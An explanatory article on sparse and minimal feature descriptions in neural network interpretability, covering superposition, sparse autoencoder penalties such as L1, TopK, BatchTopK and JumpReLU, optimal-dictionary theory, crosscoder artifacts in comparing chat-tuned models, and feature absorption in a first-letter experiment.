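# Sparsity and minimality in the features that neural networks learn

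## What sparse and minimal mean for a learned representation

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through layers of simple units that each compute a number. An *activation* is the number one unit computes for one input, or the list of these numbers for a whole layer. In a large language model, that list typically has thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. Many of their methods aim for *sparse* descriptions, in which nearly every entry is zero, hoping to find a small, clean set of concepts. "Minimal ontology" is a convenient name for that goal, though no established method has that name. Sparsity and minimality are separate properties, and a method can increase one while reducing the other.

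### Features, directions and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, for example "this text is about tennis". The simplest arrangement would give every feature its own neuron. Some image models do contain neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed that such *monosemantic* neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are instead *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties.

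Researchers therefore look for directions as well as neurons. An activation with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space, and on the linear view each feature has a direction in that space. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline reporting Djokovic's win over Nadal in the Wimbledon final. Its activation would combine directions for tennis, each player, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Only the step from features to activation is linear here. Detecting that a text is about tennis can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

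The best-known evidence for this view comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The view remains a hypothesis. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates the weak claim that some concepts have directions from the strong claim that all do, and reports counterexamples to the strong claim in some models.

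Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways. The first is a harmless rotation, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with two features on two neurons. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the two feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. The second is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap.

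To see how superposition works, suppose that each of two features is on with probability p, independently of the other, and that the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. Then h is 1 when only the first feature is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither is. The code fails only when both are on, because h is then also 0. Both are on with probability p², or one input in 10,000 when p = 0.01. At that p, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder recovers half of it, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on features that seldom occur together and on a nonlinear step that filters out the interference.

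Networks can learn such arrangements during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls the intermediate case "partial representation", in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. The number of neurons in a layer is therefore a poor guide to the number of concepts it represents.

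### Dictionaries

To recover the features of a trained network, researchers fit a *dictionary* to its activations, so that

x ≈ Dz.

Here x is the activation vector, D is a matrix whose m columns are directions, and z is a list of m coefficients, most of them zero. A column together with its coefficient is called a *latent*. The word is deliberately weaker than "feature" because a latent may not match anything the network represents. The *dictionary size* m is the total number of latents, and *L0*, or k, is the number with a nonzero coefficient on a given input. The usual tool for fitting D is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active latents. A *transcoder* is a similar dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input.

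These ideas predate large language models. Thorpe compared several ways for neurons to code coloured shapes in 1989. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding described data as sparse combinations of dictionary directions. In the 2000s, compressed sensing theory established when one can recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. After the toy models of 2022, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and by 2024 researchers had fitted dictionaries of 16 million latents to GPT-4 and 34 million to Claude 3 Sonnet.

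The researcher chooses m before training starts, so those last figures should not be read as counts of concepts. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, only about 12 million of the latents ever became active. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, cautioned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features, since many of them probably overlap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out, however, that a code that gives every concept its own unit needs at least as many units as there are concepts.

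### Five quantities that "minimal" can refer to

A claim that a description is minimal is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is minimized. At least five such quantities are in use, and different families of methods address each one.

| Quantity | What it counts | Methods that aim to keep it low |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input (L0, k) | Nonzero entries of z on one input | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders |
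| Dictionary size (m) | All the latents available for any input | Networks built to use few internal variables; for an SAE, the researcher's choice of m |
| Nonzero weights ("weight L0") | Connections that remain in the network itself | Weight-sparse training |
| Parts needed per input | Pieces of the network that one answer depends on | Parameter decomposition, which splits trained weights into components |
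| Total bits | Length of a message that transmits the data, including the codes and the dictionary | Choosing a dictionary by description length |

None of these determines the others. A network with few connections may need all of them for every answer, while one with billions may need only a small share for any given answer. The terminology can also confuse readers, since Peng and colleagues call the maximum number of active features per input the "description length", which in information theory means a number of bits. For sparse dictionaries, the most important conflict is between the top two rows of the table, and it can arise even in a very small world.

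### Coloured shapes

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows Thorpe's coloured shapes to compare codes. Take three colours and three shapes, and suppose that each input shows one object. Suppose also that the network represents a red square as the sum of a "red" direction and a "square" direction, and likewise for the other eight objects. Two dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly:

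- The *attribute dictionary* has 6 latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. Every object activates 2 of them.
- The *combination dictionary* has 9 latents, one for each coloured shape. Its "red square" column is simply the red direction plus the square direction, and every object activates 1 latent.

Reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries, so it cannot distinguish them. Penalizing the number of active latents favors the combination dictionary, which is sparser but has more latents in total. Penalizing the total number of latents favors the attribute dictionary.

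With three colours and three shapes, the two dictionaries differ by only three latents, but the difference grows quickly. For a attributes with v values each, the attribute dictionary has a × v latents with a active, and the combination dictionary has v to the power a latents with one active. With five attributes of four values, the attribute dictionary has 20 latents with 5 active, and the combination dictionary has 1,024 with 1 active. Other dictionaries fall between these extremes, such as one that groups four of the five attributes into two pairs and leaves the fifth alone, which has 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 latents with 3 active.

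Peng and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off. Suppose that a dictionary of M latents, with at most K active at once, describes a set of activations exactly. Suppose also that every group of K latents occurs together in freely varying proportions, and that the directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine the coefficients. Then any exact dictionary with fewer than M latents must activate at least 2K of them on some input. For the coloured shapes, the combination dictionary has M = 9 and K = 1, and the dictionary of 6 latents has 2 active, which is exactly the minimum of 2K.

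Under the same conditions, no exact dictionary can have a lower active count than the original. The combination dictionary can use 1 active latent where the attribute dictionary uses 2 because the attribute dictionary does not meet those conditions. No object is both red and green, and every colour and shape appears at the same fixed strength. If the strengths varied independently, a faintly red square would no longer be a multiple of the "red square" column, and one latent would not be enough to reconstruct it. Whether a combined latent is worthwhile therefore depends on the data as well as on the objective. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who looks out every day on a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The speaker has fewer words to remember and say until a tree appears alone, and then needs another word to indicate that the sidewalk is missing.

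### Why people want few concepts, and whose concepts they are

The first attraction is that explanations get shorter. Someone who learns the 20 meanings in the attribute dictionary can read the code for all 1,024 objects. Olah argues more generally that when a network composes independent features, the number of parts a person needs to understand grows linearly, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that decomposability, where each feature has a meaning that does not depend on the values of the others, lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads.

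Auditing is another reason. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as one of the field's goals. An auditor who wants to inspect everything a system might represent has to go through the whole dictionary, so a small m helps. An engineer who wants to explain one answer can work with a very large dictionary, but benefits from a small k. Both want a simple description, but the coloured shapes show that the same description may not suit both.

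The most ambitious hope is to find the concepts that the network itself uses. Sharkey and colleagues contrast two approaches. In the first, researchers start from human concepts and search the network for components that match them. In the second, they take the network apart and then work out what the pieces do, so they must decide how to carve it "at its joints". Sharkey and colleagues favour this second kind of reverse engineering for networks whose methods may be unfamiliar. They cite a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect and would probably not have included in a list of human concepts drawn up beforehand.

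This hope requires care with the word *ontology*. In philosophy, an ontology is an inventory of what exists. In work on AI, it usually means the set of concepts into which a system divides the world. In this second sense, the network has an ontology if it uses concepts at all, and so does any description people fit to it. These two ontologies can differ in size and content. In the example above, the network's ontology has six members because it adds a colour direction to a shape direction, yet the nine-latent dictionary describes its activations without error.

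A concept can also be readable from a network's activations without being one of the network's own features. Olah considers a network that has one neuron for each coloured shape and nothing else. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations, would easily detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red objects. Olah thinks it wrong to credit this network with a "red" feature, because the concept comes from the person who fitted the probe. Shi and colleagues accordingly grade claims about features by the evidence behind them. Reading a value from an activation does not establish that one has found the network's own direction for it, and neither result shows that the network's behaviour depends on it. Showing that dependence requires an intervention, such as removing the feature and observing the output.

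There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues reject "any function of the input" as too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They reject "any property that humans understand" as too narrow because a model of protein folding might use a chemical structure that nobody has described. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that some interpretable units are not concepts in the philosopher's sense. A unit might track the model's own uncertainty or correspond to a whole proposition. "Feature" is a more neutral word than "concept" because it covers these cases too.

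A list of features may also be too simple for an ontology. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful vectors can miss information about how things relate. This problem arises with the coloured shapes when a scene contains two objects. A red circle with a blue square activates the latents for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a blue circle with a red square. The six-latent dictionary gives both scenes the same code, so a network that can tell them apart must represent which colour goes with which shape in some way that those six latents leave out.

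## How a sparsity penalty selects features

Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity term can make training favour one over the other. Researchers use several versions of that term, and their choice affects which latents they end up studying.

### Training a sparse dictionary

The researcher first collects activations, by running a large body of text through the network and recording the vector x at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for instance, recorded activations three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and rescaled each one to length 1. Training then repeats four steps on batches of these vectors:

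1. *Encode.* The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset to each entry and replaces negative results with zero, an operation with the name ReLU: z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).
2. *Reconstruct.* The decoder adds up the dictionary's columns in the proportions z and restores the offset b, so that x̂ = Dz + b.
3. *Penalise.* The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a charge for activity in z.
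4. *Update.* Gradient descent changes the matrices and offsets slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Without the offsets, the objective is

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The second term is the *L1 penalty*, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The L1 penalty is a substitute for penalizing the number of active latents, L0, which would be more natural. L0 stays the same when a coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so its gradient is zero there and gradient descent can't use it. The L1 penalty falls steadily as a coefficient shrinks, so gradient descent can reduce it.

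Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every dictionary column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken et al. prevented this by fixing the length of each column at 1. Later work instead multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its column. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the two versions have the same optimal dictionaries, up to scaling.

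Olshausen and Field's 1996 sparse coding objective had the same two parts. They applied it to images as a model of how the brain processes what the eyes see. Classical sparse coding searches for the best z for each input separately, whereas the SAEs that researchers have fitted to language models since 2023 compute z in a single pass through the encoder. A single pass takes much less computation than a search, but it can produce a worse z.

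### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty charges for the size of a coefficient as well as for its presence. Suppose that a latent's direction is perpendicular to all the others and that the correct strength is a. The best coefficient then minimises

½(a − z)² + λz,

where the ½ only simplifies the arithmetic. The slope of this expression is z − a + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best coefficient is 0.8. The loss there is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, whereas the correct answer, z = 1, costs 0.20. Training therefore settles on a systematic underestimate, which researchers call *shrinkage*.

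The penalty reduces the strength of every active latent by 0.2, so weak latents lose the largest share. A strength of 0.4 falls to 0.2, and any strength below 0.2 falls to zero. A fixed penalty of 0.2 for each active latent would leave a strength of 1 unchanged, because reducing it to 0.8 would not lower the penalty.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a related difficulty with the ReLU encoder. When a feature is absent, the encoder's raw output for it is low but sometimes positive, so the latent fires by mistake. Lowering the encoder's offset removes these false activations but also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount. The encoder therefore needs separate mechanisms to determine whether a latent is on and how strongly.

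### Controlling the number of active latents

Three newer designs separate those two decisions. The table shows the results of applying each of them, and the L1 penalty, to two invented inputs with four latents. We assume that the directions are perpendicular and that the encoder's raw values are the correct strengths.

| Rule | Input A: raw values 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | Input B: raw values 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
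|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

*TopK*, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on autoencoders, keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the surviving values down, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of tuning λ. At equal sparsity, Gao and colleagues found better reconstruction than with ReLU autoencoders, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. They also found fewer spurious activations. Simple text patterns describing TopK latents matched more than 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as patterns describing ReLU latents did, with only slightly lower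 precision.

TopK's weakness is that it uses the same k for every input, so in the table it discards a value of 0.5 from input A but keeps 0.2 in input B. Large dictionaries also tend to have *dead latents*, which stop firing during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7 per cent in their dictionary of 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

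*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the fixed k by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that each input has k active latents only on average. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimisation, where a multiplier sets the penalty on activity. TopK implies a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK implies one shared by the whole batch. In one trained dictionary, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which carries little information, activated very few.

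During BatchTopK training, the latents that stay active for one input depend on which other inputs share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training by estimating one fixed threshold for the dictionary. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity setting tested, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

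*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is λ times L0 itself, so the slope is missing again, because moving a threshold changes the count of active latents in jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by using the average loss over many inputs. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off for only a few of them, so the average changes smoothly. They estimate its slope from the inputs on which the latent's raw value falls in a narrow window around θ. Training raises the threshold if switching the latent off on those inputs would add less than λ to the reconstruction error, and lowers it if doing so would add more.

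JumpReLU adds two settings, the starting threshold and the width of that window. Bussmann and colleagues also object that a researcher cannot choose L0 in advance and has to train several autoencoders with different values of λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already proposed fixing this with a penalty of λ(L0/target − 1)², which is lowest when L0 is at the target. A persistent problem with both JumpReLU and TopK is that a small group of latents fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret. These latents made up less than 0.06 per cent of a JumpReLU dictionary of about 131,000.

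These designs have improved reconstruction more clearly than interpretability. In a blind test by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five people rated 405 latents from JumpReLU, TopK and an older thresholded design, and the three designs received similar ratings for interpretability. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which they treat as the state of the art, still mix correlated features when the researcher sets L0 wrongly.

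### What the penalty costs for a red square

None of these refinements addresses the choice between separate and combined concepts. To compute the penalty for the coloured shapes, let the colour and shape directions all have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the activation for a red square then has length √2, about 1.41.

The attribute dictionary represents the red square with two coefficients of 1, so their L1 norm is 2. The combination dictionary has a column that points in the direction of the red square. That column must also have length 1, so its coefficient is √2 and the L1 norm is about 1.41, which is 29 per cent lower. Both reconstructions are exact. Allowing for shrinkage does not change the ranking. With the ½ convention and λ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.36 for the attribute dictionary and 0.26 for the combination dictionary.

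An L1 penalty favors one latent for "red square" over separate latents for "red" and "square" because a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The penalty measures the length of a path from the origin to the activation, with one segment per active latent, and the path through "red" and then "square" is longer than the direct line. With five perpendicular attributes of length 1, the path through all five has length 5, while the direct line has length √5, about 2.24.

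An L0 penalty makes the bias stronger, since the penalty is 2λ for the attribute code and λ for the combined code. TopK with k = 1 rules out the attribute dictionary because one latent cannot express both colour and shape. With k = 2, both dictionaries reach zero error, so the objective does not distinguish between them. Gao and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the space with directions, but it would reveal no structure.

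Six latents are too few for all nine combined columns, so the attribute dictionary has an advantage at that size. But if all nine objects are equally common, adding a seventh latent for "red square" lowers the average L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.93, and each further combined column lowers it by the same amount. The objective therefore rewards adding more specific latents, even though the six general ones already described the data completely.

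### The theory of optimal dictionaries

Dorrell asks what any dictionary must look like once training has minimised the L1 objective. The analysis assumes nothing about how the data arose, but it does require that columns have length 1, that coefficients are never negative, and that every input gets the best possible code, with no encoder error. It therefore describes an ideal that real SAEs only approximate.

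The central result relates the angle between two latents to the pattern in which they fire. For latents 1 and 2, the activity of latent 2 is first rescaled so that its average is 0 and its lowest value is −1. At an optimum, the range it covers on inputs where latent 1 is off must then contain −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two latents' directions. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) The full condition applies the same test to all the latents together. If the full condition fails, a small change to the code lowers the loss.

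Latents that vary independently pass easily. For example, red and square pass because objects that are not red include both squares and other shapes. Two latents that are never off together fail if their directions are similar, because one could replace part of the other's contribution.

The condition is most restrictive for hierarchical features. Consider a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" fires. On every input where "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its range there is the single point −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general concept and a separate special case of it. It can contain mutually exclusive latents, such as one for each breed, or a "dog" latent that does not fire on labradors (a failure known as absorption). The absence of a general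 "dog" latent does not show that the network lacks the concept, since the objective would have removed such a latent anyway.

This condition compares the latents already in the dictionary. Dorrell also derives a test for whether adding one would help: a new latent can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on any input is longer than λ. With λ = 0.2, shrinkage leaves the attribute dictionary with an error of 0.2 along the colour direction and 0.2 along the shape direction, which combine to 0.28, so a new latent can lower its loss. The combination dictionary's error is exactly 0.2, so a new latent would not help. "Red" and "square" can therefore be a stable pair and still be replaced when the dictionary grows.

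With enough latents, one optimal solution assigns a separate latent to every data point. Smaller dictionaries can do equally well when the data have a simple shape. In the limit of very small λ, Dorrell's rule is to count the rays needed to reach every data point from the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In one experiment, Dorrell gave a dictionary 30 latents for cross-shaped data, and only four became active, one for each arm. The same count for the coloured shapes gives nine, because each object lies on its own ray. Real activations vary in so many ways that the number of rays, and so the number of useful latents, has no obvious upper limit below the number of data points.

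The theory also accounts for the pairs of latents that other researchers had found in Gemma 2, which point in opposite directions and fire on a large share of inputs. For a quantity that varies along a single line, the optimal dictionary has one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise it has two latents that point in opposite directions from the median, so a pair of latents can represent the two halves of a single variable.

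Dorrell tested the angle condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text that resembled the training data. Violations appeared when the SAE processed computer code or French and German Wikipedia. For example, one latent that fired on occasional French loan words in English fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. These results are good evidence that real SAEs take on the structure that the objective imposes, but the test is incomplete because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and because beyond pairs Dorrell checked only samples of up to 100 latents at a time.

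### When the penalty invents a difference between two models

How a penalty adds up lengths also matters when researchers compare two models. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary that two models share. Each latent has one coefficient for a given input but two columns, one for reconstructing each model's activation. Researchers use crosscoders to find what fine-tuning, a further round of training, changed. If a latent's column for the original model has shrunk nearly to zero, they would naturally infer that fine-tuning introduced the concept.

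Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this reading is often wrong. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version Google tuned for chat, using activations from a middle layer. They trained two crosscoders with 73,728 latents each, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both had about 100 active latents per input. They called a latent "chat-only" if its base column was at most a fifth as long as its chat column.

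The L1 penalty can produce false chat-only latents in two ways. The first is an extreme form of shrinkage. When a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base column to zero, leaving the concept's contribution to the base model in the reconstruction error. The second, *latent decoupling*, arises because the crosscoder's penalty multiplies each coefficient by the sum of the two column lengths. Suppose a concept has a column of length 1 in each model and a coefficient of 1. A single shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and a base-only latent plus a chat-only latent have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The reconstructions are also identical, so the objective does not favor the shared latent over the two separate ones.

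An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations concatenated would penalize the shared column by its overall L2 norm, giving a penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for the pair. The same bias that merges "red" and "square" would therefore have kept a shared concept as a single feature.

To detect latents wrongly flagged as specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each latent's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They counted a latent as falsely flagged if the ratio exceeded 0.6. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models.

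| Models compared | L1: latents flagged as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents flagged as new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat tuning | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat tuning | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat tuning | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical tuning | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
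| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning tuning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK flagged far fewer latents than L1, but no fewer genuine ones. In the Gemma chat comparison, with a much stricter cut-off of 0.2, BatchTopK found 301 specific latents and L1 found 13.

An intervention supported the diagnosis. Minder and colleagues added selected latents to the base model's activation, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. With all the latents added, both crosscoders closed 78 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, so the two dictionaries held about the same information. But column lengths predicted which latents closed more of the gap only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Among its 3,176 most chat-specific latents by that measure, the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the lower half 6 per cent.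 In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower.

BatchTopK helps because it counts active latents, so one shared latent uses less of the budget than two private ones. Here again, lowering L0 can require a larger dictionary size m. If a concept is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one, representing it with a single active latent per input takes three latents: shared, base-only and chat-only. The L1 crosscoder can use just the last two, with both active when the concept is active in both models.

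BatchTopK has its own bias, which favours shared latents. It ranks a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. This bias matters for interpreting the zeros in the table, since 13 BatchTopK latents in the medical comparison had ratios below 0.2 even though none passed the column-length test. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget to remove the bias, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that has begun to fire in new contexts.

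## What happens when concepts occur together

Real concepts are seldom independent. Texts about tennis, for example, are usually also about sport, and the word "short" always starts with S. When concepts occur together, training can lower the loss by learning latents that do not match the network's features. Which latents it learns depends on how many the dictionary has and how many of them may be active at once.

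| Failure | When it arises | What happens to a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | One concept implies another, and each has a latent | The general latent stays silent on inputs where the specific one fires |
| Hedging | Two concepts are correlated, and only one has a latent | The latent's direction picks up part of the other concept |
| Mixing from a wrong L0 | Concepts are correlated, and too few or too many latents are active | The latents' directions pick up parts of several concepts |

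### Counting the gain from absorption

Suppose a parent concept, such as "starts with S", occurs on 100 inputs, and a child concept, such as "short", occurs on 20 of those inputs and no others. If each concept has a latent that fires whenever the concept is present, the parent latent fires 100 times and the child latent fires 20 times, for a total of 120.

If the child latent's column is instead the sum of both directions, that latent alone reconstructs the whole activation on the 20 shared inputs, so the parent latent can stay off. The parent latent then fires 80 times and the child latent 20 times, for a total of 100, and the reconstruction is the same. But the parent latent now misses 20 of the 100 inputs that start with S. These misses don't show up if one looks only at the inputs on which the parent latent fires, because all of those start with S.

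Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect *feature absorption* and proved that training can reach it gradually. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular parent and child directions of length 1, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's encoder direction is f₁ − δf₂, and the child latent's column is f₂ + δf₁. On an input with both concepts, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

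(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for every δ. The sum of all activations over the 100 inputs is 120 − 20δ, so every small increase in δ lowers the L1 penalty.

The proof allows the child latent's column to grow to a length of √2. If the penalty also accounts for column length, the total for the fully absorbed code is 80 + 20 × 1.41, or about 108, which is still less than 120. An L0 penalty doesn't fall until the parent latent stops firing, and then it falls by the full 20. Under TopK, each saved activation leaves room for another latent, which improves the reconstruction.

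Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction in small simulations. They trained a dictionary of four latents on four perpendicular features, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the parent latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the two unrelated latents were unaffected. When the parent's strength varied, its latent still fired at 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1, but did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The effect also appeared without a strict hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent latent fired at only 0.67 on shared inputs. A BatchTopK dictionary showed the same pattern.

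Repeated absorption leads to *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Suppose the 100 parent inputs fall into five kinds of 20, each with its own latent. The faithful code then has 200 activations, because each input activates both the parent latent and the latent for its kind. Absorbing each kind removes 20 activations, so after all five are absorbed, 100 remain and the parent latent never fires. The parent direction is then present only as a part of the other five latents' columns. A larger dictionary has room for more such kinds, so its broad latents can fail to fire on more of the inputs they should cover.

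Splitting can be harmless. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with uppercase "L". Together they cover the words that start with that letter, and a researcher can easily find both. (A single multidimensional feature can also split, without any hierarchy.) Absorption is more misleading because the general latent remains in the dictionary and looks intact.

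### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a task with easily checked answers, naming the first letter of a word. Each prompt gave the model some solved examples, such as "tartan" with the letter T, followed by a new word. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe to recognise each letter. They judged the latents against these probes.

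Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probes. At low L0, the best latent for a letter rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. At high L0, it fired on most of the right words but also on wrong ones.

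A latent can miss a word when another latent supplies the same direction. For example, latent 6510 in layer 3 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which fires on forms of that word, did. The column of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

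Chanin and colleagues then set individual latents to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from that latent's column before zeroing the latent, so the model's answer depended on the absorbed direction itself.

They turned this diagnosis into a measurement with four steps:

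1. *Find the main latents.* For each letter, take the latent that best predicts it, and add others as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. A letter that needs more than one latent counts as split.
2. *Find the gaps.* Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent but the probe gives the right letter.
3. *Find the substitute.* Estimate how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the right letter relative to its average score for the others.
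4. *Count the absorptions.* A word counts if one latent's effect exceeds every other latent's by at least 1.0 and that latent's cosine with the probe is above 0.025.

The *absorption rate* is the number of these words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably understates the problem, because it leaves out words where several latents share the substitution or the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model moves the letter information to the position where it answers, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version that omits the removal step and requires the substitute to supply at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe direction. This version is easier to apply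 to other concepts, but it does not show that the model uses that component.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate varied widely between letters and rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a very high rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,536 latents with an average of 40 active.

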